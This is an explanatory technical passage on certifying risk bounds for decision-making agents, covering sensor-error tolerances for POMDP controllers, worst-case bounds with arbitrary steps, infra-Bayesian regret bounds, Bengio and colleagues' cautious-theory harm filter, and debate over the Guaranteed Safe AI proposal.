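An engineer can calculate how inaccurate a sensor model would have to be for the plan to fail, even without knowing how inaccurate it is. For the tiger controller, the risk at the first door is 3.0% at an accuracy of 0.85 and reaches 5% at about 0.813. The controller can therefore tolerate an error of about 0.037 in the sensor's probabilities.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, generalize this calculation to any finite-state controller. The user specifies the controller, a POMDP with observation probabilities $Z_0$, and the largest acceptable loss of value, $\Delta$. The task is to find the largest $\delta$ such that

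$$V_{Z_0}-V_{Z'}\le\Delta \quad\text{for every } Z' \text{ with } |Z'(o\mid a,s')-Z_0(o\mid a,s')|\le\delta,$$

where $V_Z$ is the controller's expected total reward when the observation probabilities are $Z$. All the probabilities can shift at once, but an observation that is impossible in the original model has to stay impossible. With a reward of −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, $\Delta$ is the acceptable increase in risk.

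A larger $\delta$ allows more sensor models, so the worst-case value can only fall or stay the same. The algorithm can therefore use bisection, testing $\delta=0.5$, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. After 24 halvings, the remaining interval is smaller than $10^{-7}$.

Each test requires a worst-case calculation, and its difficulty depends on whether the errors in the sensor model are static or dynamic. The static version is NP-hard, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities. In the dynamic version, the probabilities may depend on the whole history, but Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to let them depend on the controller's memory state, so the calculation takes polynomial time.

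The dynamic version splits each step of the run into two. The state first changes with its known probabilities, and the observation then updates the controller's memory with probabilities from the ranges. A solver that combined the two could choose combined probabilities that no real sensor would produce. The dynamic tolerance is never larger than the static one, so it is safe to use in either case.

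(The printed definition allows the total probability of all observations that lead to the same memory state to shift by only $\delta$. If each of two memory states has two such observations, the total can shift by $2\delta$, so the calculation could overstate the tolerance. This doesn't affect problems with two observations, such as the tiger problem.)

The table shows the dynamic tolerances for three standard problems.

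| Problem | 5% loss of value | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Deciding when to feed a crying baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| Rover sampling rocks on a 5 × 5 grid | 0.141 | 0.706 | Can't occur |

The tiger plan tolerates very little error because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward behind the other door. The rover plan loses at most 35% of its value, however wrong its sensor model is. Kraske and colleagues tried at least 100,000 random sensor models at the limits of each tolerance, and none lowered a plan's value noticeably more than the algorithm predicted.

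The dynamic version took about 31 minutes on a rover problem whose Markov chain had 1.5 million states. The static version took about three and a half hours on a smaller rover problem and ran out of memory on a six-step tiger problem.

The two versions can give different answers, as in another rover example. The rover measures the size of the sand grains ahead and then their texture. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones. When the grains are large and angular, the rover gets stuck if it reads them as large and smooth or as small and angular. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can make the texture reading wrong after a reading of "large" and correct after a reading of "small". Under static uncertainty, the texture reading must be equally reliable in both cases. For a 10% loss of value, the tolerance is 0.101 in the dynamic version and 0.108 in the static one.

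Tolerances can also help an engineer choose between plans. Kraske and colleagues compare two plans for inspecting factory parts, one for a measuring machine that is 99% accurate and one for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each plan accepts roughly one faulty part in a hundred when its machine works as expected, but the plan for the less accurate machine can tolerate much more measurement error before it accepts too many faulty parts.

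Setting a tolerance doesn't show that the real sensor is within it, so the engineer still needs test data or a monitor. Kraske and colleagues' method also treats the transition probabilities and the initial belief as correct. It doesn't allow for readings that the model rules out, such as one caused by a loose cable.

### Adding arbitrary behavior to the class

To cover errors of any kind, an engineer can enlarge the class so that at each step, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, anything may happen. Otherwise, the environment follows the original model. In the worst case, every arbitrary step leads straight to harm. If a plan has a risk of $r$ over $n$ steps in the original model, its worst-case risk in the enlarged class is

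$$1-(1-r)(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

In the special case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, a plan that is certain to be safe in the original model stays safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a plan with an original risk of 1%, the bound on risk grows as follows.

| Steps | $\varepsilon$ = 1% | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% | $\varepsilon$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
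| 100 | 63.8% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63.6% | 10.4% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63.6% |

When $n\varepsilon$ is small, the extra risk is about $n\varepsilon$, as in the $k\varepsilon$ bound for small model errors. A robot that takes one step per second for a day needs an $\varepsilon$ below about one in two million to keep its certified risk within 5%. No realistic amount of testing could establish a probability that small for every kind of event.

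The bound is much better if the engineer can limit what an arbitrary step does. Suppose a robot keeps two cells away from a ledge, an unmodeled disturbance can push it at most one cell, and the robot always returns to its original distance in the next normal step. It falls only if two disturbances occur in a row. Over 1,000 steps with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the probability of a fall is at most about 0.1%, compared with 63% if a single disturbance could cause harm. A safety margin can therefore protect against errors that the engineer can't describe in detail, as long as their size has a known limit.

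### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis is a complete environment. In *Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of articles that began in 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead allow a hypothesis to be a set of environments, and the agent judges a plan by its worst result in that set. A hypothesis can therefore describe one regularity and leave everything else open, but the true environment still has to belong to one of the sets.

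The delivery robot shows how this helps. Suppose each trip across the hall earns 1 and a skid loses 16, while a longer route always earns 0.3. If the skid probability is 5%, crossing the hall earns 0.2 per trip on average, so the longer route is better. A Bayesian robot that considers only skid probabilities of exactly 1% and exactly 20% may settle on 1%, as Berk's theorem predicts, and keep crossing because it expects to earn 0.84 per trip.

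The candidates could instead be the hypotheses that the skid probability is "at most 1%" and "at most 20%". The true environment satisfies the second hypothesis, even if the skid probability changes with the weather. Crossing could earn as little as −2.2 under this hypothesis, so the longer route, which earns 0.3, is the best plan for the worst case. A suitable infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed to eventually average a reward of at least about 0.3.

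Such guarantees are called *regret bounds*. Regret is the reward the agent could have secured minus the reward it earned. Here, the reward it could have secured is the best worst-case reward under a hypothesis that contains the true environment, which may be well below the best reward in that environment. For example, if the true skid probability were 0.1%, crossing would earn 0.984, but the hypothesis "at most 20%" would still guarantee only 0.3, so the agent also needs the narrower hypothesis.

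In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove bounds for cases where nature can choose a different distribution from the set in each round, depending on what has happened so far. They don't address how to compute the agent's decisions efficiently. The bounds require many rounds and hypotheses with enough structure for the agent to learn from its results.

The main difficulty for safety is that the agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. If an action might destroy the robot, and the robot can find out only by trying it, no learning method can guarantee low regret. In earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy dealt with this by letting the agent hand control to an adviser who avoids such actions. Regret bounds also allow some harm during learning. If the total regret after $T$ trips is $\sqrt{T}$, then after 10,000 trips the average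 is only 0.01 per trip, but the total is 100, which is enough to allow six skids.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues make the stronger assumption that one of the agent's theories is exactly right and has a prior probability above zero. Each theory predicts the observations and gives a probability of harm for each proposed action. The agent blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

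To decide which theories are plausible, the agent ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $P^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step. While the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns is at least the true probability of harm.

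The proof uses the same inequality as the sequential test. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by its current probability doesn't rise on average. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta P^*$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Unless that happens, its probability stays above $\alpha$ and the theory remains in the set. The proof allows observations to depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions.

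The bound can fail if no theory is right. If the delivery robot's only theories put the probability of a skid at 1% and 20%, and the true probability is 5%, the robot will almost surely drop the 20% theory eventually. Its upper bound on the risk of a skid then falls to 1%, below the true risk. Bengio and colleagues note that for independent observations, their convergence result still applies to the theories closest to the truth. But a bound on harm under the closest theory may not hold in the true environment.

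The method can also be too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, where the agent had to learn which arms paid well and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. The true payout rule was one of 1,024 candidates, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee required $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the agent rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and often caused explosions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as an agent that averaged the candidate rules' predictions.

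The bound also applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. With a limit of 10% per action and up to 25 actions, even an agent that knew the true theory often caused an explosion.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make AI systems safe using the same elements as a POMDP certificate: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves a bound on the risk. One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. But people may be unable to check a model that works for an AI system, which weakens the second reply.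 Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behavior may not be both accurate and understandable, and suggest instead a set of possible behaviors with a proof that covers all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the proposal, asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. If the set is too small, the proof may not cover what people do, and if it includes almost everything, the bound may be useless, as with arbitrary steps.

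Scale is the other major objection, since even a model with ten true-or-false features has over a million transition probabilities per action. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proofs are laborious even for simple software, and they expect AI systems to automate much of the work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantial, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Another commenter on the post doubts that useful bounds of this kind are feasible, and argues that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee existed. But when a guarantee depends on a model, there is good reason to monitor whether the model is correct. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system. The 2026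 POMDP methods work on far smaller problems, such as rovers on grids and inspecting factory parts.
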